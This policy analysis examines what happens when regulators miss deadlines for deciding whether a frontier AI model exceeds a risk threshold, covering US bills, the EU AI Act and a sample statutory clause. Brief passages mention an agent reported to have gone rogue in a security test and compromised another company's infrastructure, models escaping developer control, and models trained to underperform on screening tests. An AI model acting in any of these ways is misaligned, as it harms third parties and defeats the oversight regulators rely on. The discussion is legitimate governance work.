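Executive Order 14409 avoids the problem of a late decision because it does not require a decision. Companies can choose whether to give the government access to their most advanced models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before a planned release, as the law firm King & Spalding explains in *from voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. If the testers need longer, the company can still release the model on schedule.

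The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to produce the framework for this testing. It is unclear whether they did. On 4 August, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) announced a letter to the administration from Warner and four other Democratic senators. The announcement referred to "basic questions" about how officials were carrying out the order and to "opaque standards" for judging whether a model threatened national security.

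The senators were political opponents of the administration, and their complaint doesn't establish whether the agencies missed the date or finished a framework without explaining it to the public. A missed deadline would have had almost no legal effect. The order sets no default outcome if the agencies are late, and executive orders normally include a clause stating that they create no rights enforceable in court. A company could continue releasing models with or without a framework.

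Warner introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061) on 21 July, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design*. The bill would require developers to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before releasing it. As King & Spalding point out, developers would not need the government's approval and would not have to fix anything the NSA found.

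The 21 days therefore work as a waiting period, but the NSA would have no power to object at the end. An antitrust agency that finds a problem during a merger's waiting period can go to court to stop the deal. The NSA would offer "voluntary security guidance", and the bill sets no deadline for it. A developer that provided access on time could release its model after 21 days whether or not the guidance had arrived.

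If a developer breaks the access rule, the size of its fine depends partly on how quickly the NSA works. The fine is at least $100,000 for each day the model is available without the NSA's guidance. Suppose a developer gives the NSA access ten days before release instead of the required 21. The daily count stops only when the NSA issues its guidance or the developer withdraws the model. If the model stayed available and the guidance came 90 days after release, the minimum fine would be $9 million. The Attorney General must first give the developer seven days to avoid the fine by withdrawing the model and providing access. The drafters probably wanted to punish developers that avoid testing altogether, and a fine based on the days of missing access would have done that more fairly.

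The bill is also vague about which models it covers. It defines a frontier model as one that shows, or could be modified to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to national security, the economy or public health. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would develop a process for deciding which capabilities meet that description. The Commerce Department would have 90 days to set up the board, which would have to meet within 120 days but would have no deadline for developing the process.

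The duty to give access would apply even before the board finished its work. Until then, developers would have to judge for themselves whether a model was above the threshold, and a developer that guessed wrong could face the daily fine. Developers would also have to register each frontier model with the National Institute of Standards and Technology before release. A developer could contest the need to register, but the bill sets no deadline for an answer and doesn't suspend the registration duty in the meantime.

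Another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, would create an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to a model. On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). An evaluation like METR's takes at least one to two weeks, so 45 days would leave time to repeat a doubtful test, while 21 days might not. The longer period makes a late finding less likely but does not settle what effect a late finding would have.

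### Emergency orders that expire

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as part of a wider draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model without approval but would have to publish a report on it, including any assessments of catastrophic risk, no later than the day of deployment.

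The government could intervene if a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the bill, such as the model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

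The Secretary of Commerce can start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and lapses after 45 days at the latest. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with a full written finding. The final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and requires a new finding on the facts at that time.

Of the American bills that would restrict models, only this one specifies what happens when an official runs out of time, and the result favours the developer. The Secretary can't issue a final order once the provisional order has lapsed, and a hearing can use up some of the time before then. A developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If the developer requests one, the Secretary can't issue a final order until that decision is made.

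Suppose the developer requests a hearing on day 10. The Secretary must decide by day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order. If the Secretary doesn't decide until day 46, the provisional order will have expired and it will be too late to replace it with a final one. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order unless the facts are "materially different". The developer could then resume using or selling the model even if officials still thought it was dangerous.

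The bill makes these orders the only way anyone in the federal government, including the president, may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other federal official could easily step in if an order lapsed. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within seven days of the lapse and explain why it happened.

There is a good argument for letting provisional orders expire after 45 days. The Secretary can impose one without completing a technical assessment, and sometimes without warning the developer first. Courts cannot review it until a final order replaces it, except on constitutional claims. Without the time limit, an order based on a weak suspicion could keep a model off the market indefinitely. The drafters could have protected developers with a less abrupt cutoff by letting the Secretary ask a judge for a short extension.

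A developer can apply to have an order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The bill sets no consequence for missing that deadline, so a delay would hurt the developer because the order would stay in force until it lapsed.

The bill sets no deadline for the decision that most resembles a threshold decision, which is how the Secretary responds to an auditor's finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed auditor, which the bill calls an independent verification organization. If the auditor determines that a model poses such a risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. The model can stay in use while the Secretary decides. A court probably couldn't force the Secretary to issue an order, since the bill makes that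 power optional.

The FRONTIER Act also handles late rules in two different ways. The Commerce Department has 180 days to issue regulations on the safety frameworks required of large developers. Developers must publish their frameworks a year after enactment even if the department has issued no regulations, because the bill itself lists what a framework has to cover. Congress took the same approach in 1984 for small producers of hazardous waste.

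A developer's duty to hire a licensed auditor begins a year after the department first licenses one with room for a client. If the department never grants a licence, the duty never begins. Meanwhile, the bill would stop states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers in this area. A department that was slow or disliked the law could therefore prevent this kind of audit nationwide by not processing applications. Large developers would still need a yearly audit by an unlicensed third party, but that audit only checks whether they follow their own frameworks, while a licensed auditor would judge whether the frameworks are good enough.

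### Waivers and unfinished drafts

Cruz's SANDBOX Act comes closest of the bills in Congress to automatic clearance, although it concerns relief from existing rules rather than whether a model is dangerous. A company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for relief from a federal rule that obstructed an AI product. The agency responsible for the rule would have 90 days to respond, and missing that deadline would count in the company's favour.

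No federal rule currently keeps a model above a capability threshold off the market, so a default of this kind could not by itself let one on. The default would matter more if Congress later passed a threshold law and let companies seek waivers from that too. Because the company would write the request that the agency failed to answer, as Verizon did, it could again be unclear which duties remained.

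Some senators have considered stronger federal powers. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Semafor reported that Cruz was working on a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. AI companies and advocacy groups had commented on a draft, but the senators had not made it public.

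The Senate talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson appeared with AI executives at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

If a bill let officials block models, its drafters would face a choice the access bills avoid, which is whether a model stays off the market while officials consider blocking it, and for how long. Every bill that hasn't passed will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Belmore reported that Warner intended to keep pushing his bill, and Democrats will control both chambers from January, so sponsors will soon have a chance to rewrite these provisions.

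### Europe's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which places the Act's strictest duties on its developer. When the developer notifies the European Commission of such a model, it can argue that the model is an exception. The Act gives the Commission no deadline for answering, and the duties apply until the Commission accepts the argument.

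Those duties include testing the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model from theft. The developer can sell the model in the EU while it waits for an answer, so a delay means spending more money and staff time on these duties but does not stop sales. This makes the absence of a deadline much easier to defend than it would be if the model were banned until the Commission decided. A company that had used a lot of computing power to train a harmless specialized model could still reasonably complain that it cannot force the Commission to answer by any particular date.

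Like other automatic restrictions, the presumption encourages the developer to send good evidence early but gives the Commission little reason to decide quickly. Unlike them, it takes effect when the model reaches the compute level, not when a deadline passes.

If a model was trained with less than 10²⁵ operations, its developer has none of the extra duties until the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and the Act sets no deadline for this decision either. Delay would therefore help the developer of a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay below that level, and hurt the developer of a harmless model above it. Once the Commission has designated a model, the developer must wait at least six months before asking it to reconsider.

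### The EU's abandoned trigger for high-risk rules

The technical standards for the AI Act's separate duties on high-risk systems were running late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed changing when those duties start. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws.

Under the proposal, the Commission would decide when enough standards and guidance were available. The duties would start six months after that decision for uses such as hiring, policing and education, and 12 months after it for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. If the Commission made no decision, the duties would still start on 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

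These backstop dates resembled a hammer clause, since the duties would have taken effect even if the Commission did nothing. But unlike the waste companies under the 1984 hammers, AI companies would have gained time from the Commission's inaction, because a decision could only bring the start forward. Any company that wanted more time therefore had a reason to argue that the standards weren't ready. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have come too late to bring the first date forward.

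The European Parliament and the member states' governments removed the Commission's decision from the version they agreed in May 2026 and turned the two backstops into fixed start dates. Companies now know when the duties begin, and the date no longer depends on when the Commission acts.

The standards could be late again, even with fixed dates. Companies would then have to comply without them, or the EU would have to pass another postponement. The Act also fixed the original start date of 2 August 2026, and legislators moved it less than three months beforehand.

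## Choosing and drafting a default for an AI threshold

No bill in Congress sets an automatic outcome for when a regulator is late in deciding whether a new model is above a threshold. A legislature that wanted one would have to weigh the risk that automatic clearance leaves a dangerous model unrestricted while the regulator is still deciding against the risk that automatic restriction holds back a safe one.

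### The basic calculation

Let p be the chance that a model is above the threshold, given that the regulator has missed its deadline. If the model is above it and stays free during the delay, the expected loss is L. If the model is below it and the law holds it back, the cost is B. Each late decision then costs pL on average under automatic clearance and (1 − p)B under automatic restriction. Restriction is the better default when

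pL > (1 − p)B, or equivalently, p > B/(B + L).

Holding back a model that is above the threshold counts as free, because the law would have restricted it anyway.

In an invented example, holding back a safe model costs $20 million over the delay, in lost sales and lost benefits to users, and leaving a dangerous one unrestricted costs $180 million on average. The two defaults cost the same when the chance that an undecided model is above the threshold is 20/(20 + 180), or 10 percent. If 20 percent of undecided models are above it, each late decision costs an average of $36 million under clearance and $16 million under restriction. If only 5 percent are, clearance costs $9 million and restriction $19 million.

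L is the hardest number to estimate because it usually combines a small chance with a very large loss. The $180 million could stand for a 2 percent chance of a $9 billion disaster. If the chance were 0.2 percent, L would be $18 million and the break-even point would rise from 10 percent to 53 percent. Two well-informed people could easily differ by that much, and they can use the formula to help find which number they disagree about, though not to settle who is right.

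B depends partly on whether the developer was already selling the model before the deadline. Cutting off a model that hospitals already use does more harm than making them wait for a new one, so the break-even point is higher for a model already on sale.

### When the default changes how often decisions are late

The formula applies to a decision that is already late, but the default also affects how many decisions are late, because it changes who wants to hurry. The table keeps the same invented costs and adds invented numbers of late decisions per 100 reviews.

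| Who causes most delay | Late models above the threshold | Late decisions under restriction | Late decisions under clearance | Total cost under restriction | Total cost under clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5% | 20 | 60 | $380 million | $540 million |
| The regulator | 20% | 60 | 20 | $960 million | $720 million |

When developers cause most of the delay, clearance costs less per late decision ($9 million, against $19 million for restriction). But clearance rewards developers for supplying evidence slowly, so three times as many decisions are late as under restriction, and restriction costs less overall. When the regulator causes most of the delay, restriction costs less per late decision, but clearance costs less overall because restriction lets the regulator put off hard decisions without consequences for itself.

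Suppose R decisions are late when the default is restriction, and C are late when the default is clearance. Restriction is then the better default when p/(1 − p) is greater than (R/C) × (B/L). With these costs, the break-even value of p falls from 10 percent to 3.6 percent when developers cause the delay, and rises to 25 percent when the regulator causes it.

These totals leave out mistakes made in a hurry. When the regulator causes most of the delay, automatic clearance saves $240 million because the regulator finishes 40 more decisions on time. But a regulator rushing to decide before a model is cleared automatically would tend to restrict models it was unsure about, and each safe model it restricted would cost at least $20 million. More than 12 such mistakes among the 40 decisions would outweigh the saving.

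Nobody has measured R and C for AI, and the nearest precedents had different results. Waste companies and new-chemical companies both stood to lose from a late decision, but the EPA met every hard-hammer date for waste and has delayed decisions on hundreds of new chemicals. One possible reason is that each waste rule covered a whole industry, whose companies could press for it together, while a chemical company waits alone and often agrees to suspend the review period. A threshold decision on one model is more like a chemical review. A legislature should therefore not assume that automatic restriction will make an AI regulator decide on time.

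### Can a hold be undone more easily than a release?

Supporters of restriction can point out that a regulator can lift a hold as soon as it finishes its tests, but nobody can recall published weights. Publication makes L much larger, because the harm continues after the regulator decides. If dangerous weights caused losses at the same rate for three years instead of 90 days, L would rise from $180 million to about $2.2 billion, and the break-even chance would fall below 1 percent.

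The argument is weaker for a model that customers can reach only through the developer's own servers, because the regulator can order the developer to switch it off, and most of the harm stops when the decision arrives. Some harm could still be permanent if, for example, the model had already helped someone design a weapon. A hold can also do permanent damage, since the developer may lose customers for good or run out of money.

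A hold on release also does not address dangers that arise inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had gone rogue during a security test and set off a hack that compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, as Rozen (2026) reported in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*. In a September letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), an AI-policy advocacy group, 20 organizations called for more examination of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally, but proposed no default for an examination that runs late.

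Models still awaiting a decision at the deadline may also be more likely than average to be above the threshold. Suppose 10 of every 100 models are above it, and the regulator finishes 80 percent of the models below the threshold on time but only 40 percent of those above it, because they are harder to assess. It would be late on 18 models below the threshold and six above it. A quarter of the late cases would then be above the threshold, compared with a tenth of all cases.

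If the regulator is late because it has too few staff, it will probably be late on safe and dangerous models alike, so the share stays at 10 percent. The EPA blames staff shortages for most of its late chemical reviews. An AI regulator with a long queue would learn little about a model from a missed deadline.

### The power to block a model by doing nothing

If a missed deadline automatically restricts a model, an administration could keep the model off the market by not deciding. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* (2026), raises a related worry about events last summer. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which forced the company to withdraw public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of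 partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The left-leaning think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects that a president could secretly hold back one company's model and let a competitor release its own, perhaps a competitor in which the president's family had invested. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to override the decision.

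Automatic clearance would stop a regulator from blocking a company by failing to decide, but the regulator could still favour a company by letting the deadline pass. Competitors would then have no decision to challenge, as Verizon's rivals found. Disclosure and a quick route to court would limit both kinds of abuse, whichever default the legislature chose.

Delay could also favour established companies. A developer with an older model on sale keeps earning while the regulator reviews its new one, but a newcomer may have nothing else to sell. This matters less if the law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, since few small companies can afford to train one.

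Opponents of regulation also worry about foreign competition. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an administration that has worked since 2025 to remove obstacles to winning the AI race, particularly against China. The effect of a hold would depend on its length. A developer with a lead of several months could stay ahead through a wait of a few weeks, but a queue like the EPA's could use up the lead.

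Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that government approval could strengthen American competitiveness because it would stop developers from giving valuable technology to rivals. This argument is most convincing for published weights, which foreign companies can download and build on, and weak for a hosted model whose weights stay private. A hold also would not slow a foreign developer selling elsewhere.

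### Refusing to let the calendar decide

Some legislators may think, with some reason, that a missed deadline should never decide a question this important. When Verizon's petition took effect, the company got a result that no commissioner had voted for, whereas an official who has to sign a decision can at least be asked to explain it.

If the law sets no default, a system simply keeps the legal status it started with when the regulator misses the deadline. Legislators who want a person to decide therefore have to say who decides next, how soon, and what the developer may do until then.

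They could also penalize the regulator for being late without settling the outcome. In the Netherlands, an applicant can send a late public body a notice of default. If two more weeks pass without a decision, the body owes the applicant €23 a day, rising to €45, for up to 42 days, according to Law & More's *Penalty for late decision*. The maximum is €1,442. That might matter to someone waiting for a building permit, but an AI developer would hardly notice it. A payment large enough to worry a regulator would use up the money it needed to finish the review. It would also go to the developer, even though a late decision on a dangerous model mainly harms other people.

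### Which side can end the delay?

In a 1989 article on gaps in contracts, the law professor Ian Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner argued that a court can deliberately choose a default rule that one side dislikes, rather than the one most people would have agreed to. That side then has a reason to reveal information or settle the point in advance. Ayres and Gertner called this a penalty default. American courts, for instance, generally won't enforce a contract for goods that omits the quantity, so buyers and sellers take care to write it down. Other scholars later questioned whether contract law contained such rules, and Ayres defended the idea in *Ya-Huh* (2006).

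The default for a late threshold decision should put the bad outcome on whoever can most easily end the delay. If the regulator is waiting for test results that only the developer has, the default should be restriction. If the developer has submitted everything and the file is waiting in the regulator's queue, pressure on the developer won't speed up the decision.

Automatic clearance works as a penalty default only if officials fear the blame enough to finish on time. In a contract, a penalty default hurts the side that stays silent. But if a missed deadline clears a dangerous model, much of the harm falls on the public rather than the regulator.

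Often both the developer and the regulator can cause delay, so a single default gives one of them a reason to stall. The legislature can instead make the default depend on which side has to act next. While the developer owes evidence, the model stays on hold and the regulator's clock stops. Once the regulator has the evidence it needs, its clock runs, and if time runs out before it decides, it has to justify the hold to someone else.

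Merger law already works partly this way, because the final 30 days normally start only when the companies have supplied their documents. The drawback is that the developer and the regulator will argue more about which of them had to act next, because the developer will say it answered the question and the regulator will say the answer was incomplete.

### Designs between a full ban and full clearance

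The legislature could hold back release but let research continue. This would protect the public from the mistakes that are hardest to reverse while making a hold less burdensome. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) would let an emergency order apply to only some users, purposes or means of access, so the Secretary of Commerce could forbid publication of the weights and still allow a hosted service. The idea of using a partial hold like this as the default for a late decision is this report's, not the bill's. Under a partial hold, the model could still escape, do damage during internal use, or become more capable while the regulator was testing an older version.

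A restriction can also expire unless someone renews it, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders do. This prevents a restriction from becoming permanent because the regulator forgot about it. But each renewal takes staff away from unfinished reviews, and a developer that is able to wait may withhold its evidence until the restriction expires. A regulator might also renew every order out of habit, so that restrictions last indefinitely anyway.

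Other proposals have no expiry date. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had set up rules and a process for reviewing models. A separate Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would keep its moratorium in place until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Both restrictions end only when another body acts, so opponents of AI development could extend them by blocking that action. Supporters may want this, but for a decision on one model, the same design would recreate the open-ended wait in chemicals law.

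The legislature could instead let a missed deadline clear the model but keep the means to intervene. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The bill contains no threshold review, so combining its shutdown duty with automatic clearance is hypothetical.

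Monitoring finds a problem only after it has begun, and a shutdown order can't reach copies of published weights. A shutdown also depends on someone in government being ready to order it, which is doubtful if the regulator has just failed to decide in 90 days. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who may shut a system down, what they may shut off and when. Shutdown duties have also been unpopular. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that contained one, and CSIS found none in the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.

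A second body could take over the decision. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to let licensed auditors see unredacted records and assessments at any time. Such an auditor would already know the model when the regulator missed its deadline and would not have to start from nothing. The bill does not let auditors make temporary threshold decisions, so that power would have to be added. The developer chooses and hires the auditor, so the auditor might hesitate to restrict a client's model, although the bill would require licensed auditors to show that they were independent of the industry.

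A court is more independent but slower, and it would need technical help. Congress is a poor choice for deciding on individual models. Under the AI Risk Evaluation Act, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems the law covers, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If Congress did nothing, the old threshold of 10²⁶ operations would stay. That check is reasonable for a change in the general rule, which can wait, but it would be unworkable for a company expecting an answer by day 90.

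A more precise rule would set different defaults for different early test results. Suppose the regulator runs a short screening test in the first 30 days, and past results suggest that 2 percent of low-scoring models and 30 percent of high-scoring models are above the threshold. A break-even point of 10 percent then supports clearing low-scoring models by default and restricting high-scoring ones. Developers could be allowed to sell models with middling scores but not to publish their weights.

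This uses more information than a single default, but it gives developers a strong incentive to game the screening test. A developer could train a model to do badly on it, or limit the model's tools during the test. The regulator would also need a record of past cases to estimate those percentages, and it would have none in its first years. Until then, a result that the regulator couldn't interpret should count as high, or developers would gain by making their models hard to test.

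### A sample clause

The illustrative clause below combines several of these designs for models that are not yet on sale. It does not come from any bill.

> (1) The regulator must deliver a written decision to the developer within 90 days of receiving the documents in the Schedule and working access to a stored copy of the model. (2) The 90-day period pauses while a lapse in funding closes the regulator, or while the developer withholds access or a document that the regulator has reasonably requested. (3) Before the deadline, the developer must not release the model unless the regulator clears it, but may continue research, testing and internal use. (4) If the regulator delivers no decision by the deadline, the ban on release continues for 60 days. A federal court may extend the ban by up to 60 days at a time if the regulator shows a substantial likelihood that the model is above the threshold.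 (5) When the ban ends, the developer may offer the model through a service it can shut off, but must not publish the weights until the regulator clears the model. (6) A tied vote is not a decision. (7) The regulator may decide after the deadline, and its decision replaces the default. (8) A restriction covers every version made from the stored copy, but a clearance covers only the stored copy.

Suppose a government shutdown begins at the end of day 70 and lasts 43 days, as the one in 2025 did. The regulator still has 20 days left when funding returns, so the deadline moves from day 90 to day 133. A developer with a safe model loses 43 days through no fault of its own, but the shutdown doesn't lead to the release of an unexamined model.

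Paragraph 2 pauses only the 90-day period, so the clause fails if the shutdown comes during the 60-day ban that follows. A 43-day shutdown starting on day 120 would still be under way when the ban expires on day 150, and the regulator might have nobody at work to ask for an extension. Pausing the 60 days as well would fix this but make the developer wait longer. It would be better to keep a few officials at work with authority to go to court.

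If four commissioners split evenly on day 88, paragraph 6 treats the tie as no decision, and the ban continues until day 150. The two who favour restriction get 60 more days of it without persuading anyone else, the opposite of Verizon's case, where the company benefited from the tie. To keep the model off the market after day 150, the regulator has to convince a judge.

An evenly divided commission might not agree to ask the judge, so the clause should let any two commissioners apply. The FRONTIER Act avoids ties by giving the Secretary of Commerce sole authority over emergency orders, but that concentrates the power that the Center for American Progress fears a president could abuse.

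**A developer that withholds access.** If the developer cuts off the regulator's access at the end of day 40 and restores it 30 days later, the regulator still has its remaining 50 days, so the deadline moves to day 120. The developer only delays its own case and cannot use this tactic to reach automatic clearance.

The same paragraph lets the regulator stall by repeatedly requesting documents. The word "reasonably" lets a developer challenge a needless request, but a lawsuit could take longer than answering it. The clause could allow pauses only for requests made in the first 45 days, with an exception for questions that arise from the tests. For a model already on sale, the deadline would need to keep running, and the missing access would need to count against the developer.

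If the developer trains the model further and submits the new version on day 80, the regulator keeps testing the stored copy and must still decide on it by day 90. The new version gets its own deadline on day 170. If the regulator clears the stored copy on time, the developer may release that copy but not the new version. If the regulator restricts the stored copy, paragraph 8 extends the restriction to the new version.

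The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach to restrictions. Unless it provides otherwise, an emergency order covers models made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the original model, and later models trained largely on the original's outputs. Without such a rule, a developer could escape a ban by making a trivial change.

If the regulator decides nothing, the ban on the stored copy ends on day 150, but under paragraph 8 the new version must still wait until at least day 170. The developer might sell the older version even if the new one has better safeguards, or stop improving the model during a review. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can exempt modified versions and must describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. Under a default, no official does either, so the clause would need a quick check, perhaps of ten days, for changes that only add safeguards.

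### Legal objections in the United States

An agency would need clear authority from Congress to restrict models in this way. Mark and Scher expect courts to apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency can't rely on vague statutory wording to claim power over an issue of great economic or political importance. A default written into a statute has an advantage because Congress itself has chosen the result.

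The developer could still argue that the government had taken its property without due process. Mark and Scher think this is a negligible risk for approval rules, but they advise legislators to define what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. A developer waiting for clearance has little legal entitlement to lose if the law bars anyone from releasing a covered model without it. The argument is much stronger if the law lets the developer deploy on day 1 and forbids deployment on day 91, because the default then takes away a business it was entitled to run.

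A prompt hearing would help in either case. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can usually try to fix the problem before an order takes effect, and at the hearing the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The sample clause provides no hearing until the regulator asks a court for an extension, possibly on day 150. Letting the developer request a hearing as soon as the default begins would be safer.

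Judges would also struggle to review a default that comes without reasons, as in the Verizon case. The FRONTIER Act's test, whether a final order was arbitrary, would not work here. The statute should therefore let the developer challenge the default itself and require the court to examine the evidence afresh, as paragraph 4 does for extensions. The regulator would have to give the judge its unfinished work, including any test results that favoured the developer.

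Free speech is a less predictable objection. The First Amendment makes it hard for the government to forbid speech before anyone has published it. Mark and Scher think it probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train a model but not the weights, because weights are instructions to a machine rather than a way for people to exchange ideas. They rely partly on a 1990s case about an encryption program, in which a federal appeals court distinguished code that programmers read from code that only a computer runs. That case does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

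If weights did count as protected speech, automatic restriction would be especially vulnerable to legal challenge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship system and held that a censor must decide quickly, then go to court to justify any ban. A rule that treated a regulator's silence as a ban and left the developer to sue would fail that test. In a 1971 case about customs officers seizing photographs, the Court gave the government 14 days to start proceedings and the trial court 60 days to decide them.

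Opponents of other licensing schemes have used *Freedman* with mixed success. In a brief for a computer scientist and an inventor, the digital-rights group EFF (2023) argued that copyright law's rules on bypassing digital locks create a licensing scheme for speech, and that the Librarian of Congress did not decide on exemptions promptly enough. The D.C. Circuit refused to strike down the rules in *Matthew Green v. DOJ*. Mark and Scher also expect courts to uphold approval rules for AI models if the procedure is fair.

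The sample clause follows *Freedman* in making the regulator go to court to extend the ban on release, but a developer could wait 150 days before that happened. Paragraph 5 is more open to this objection, because its ban on publishing weights has no end date and needs no judge's approval. A legislature worried about the objection could require court approval for that ban too, but a judge might then allow the publication of weights that nobody could later recall.
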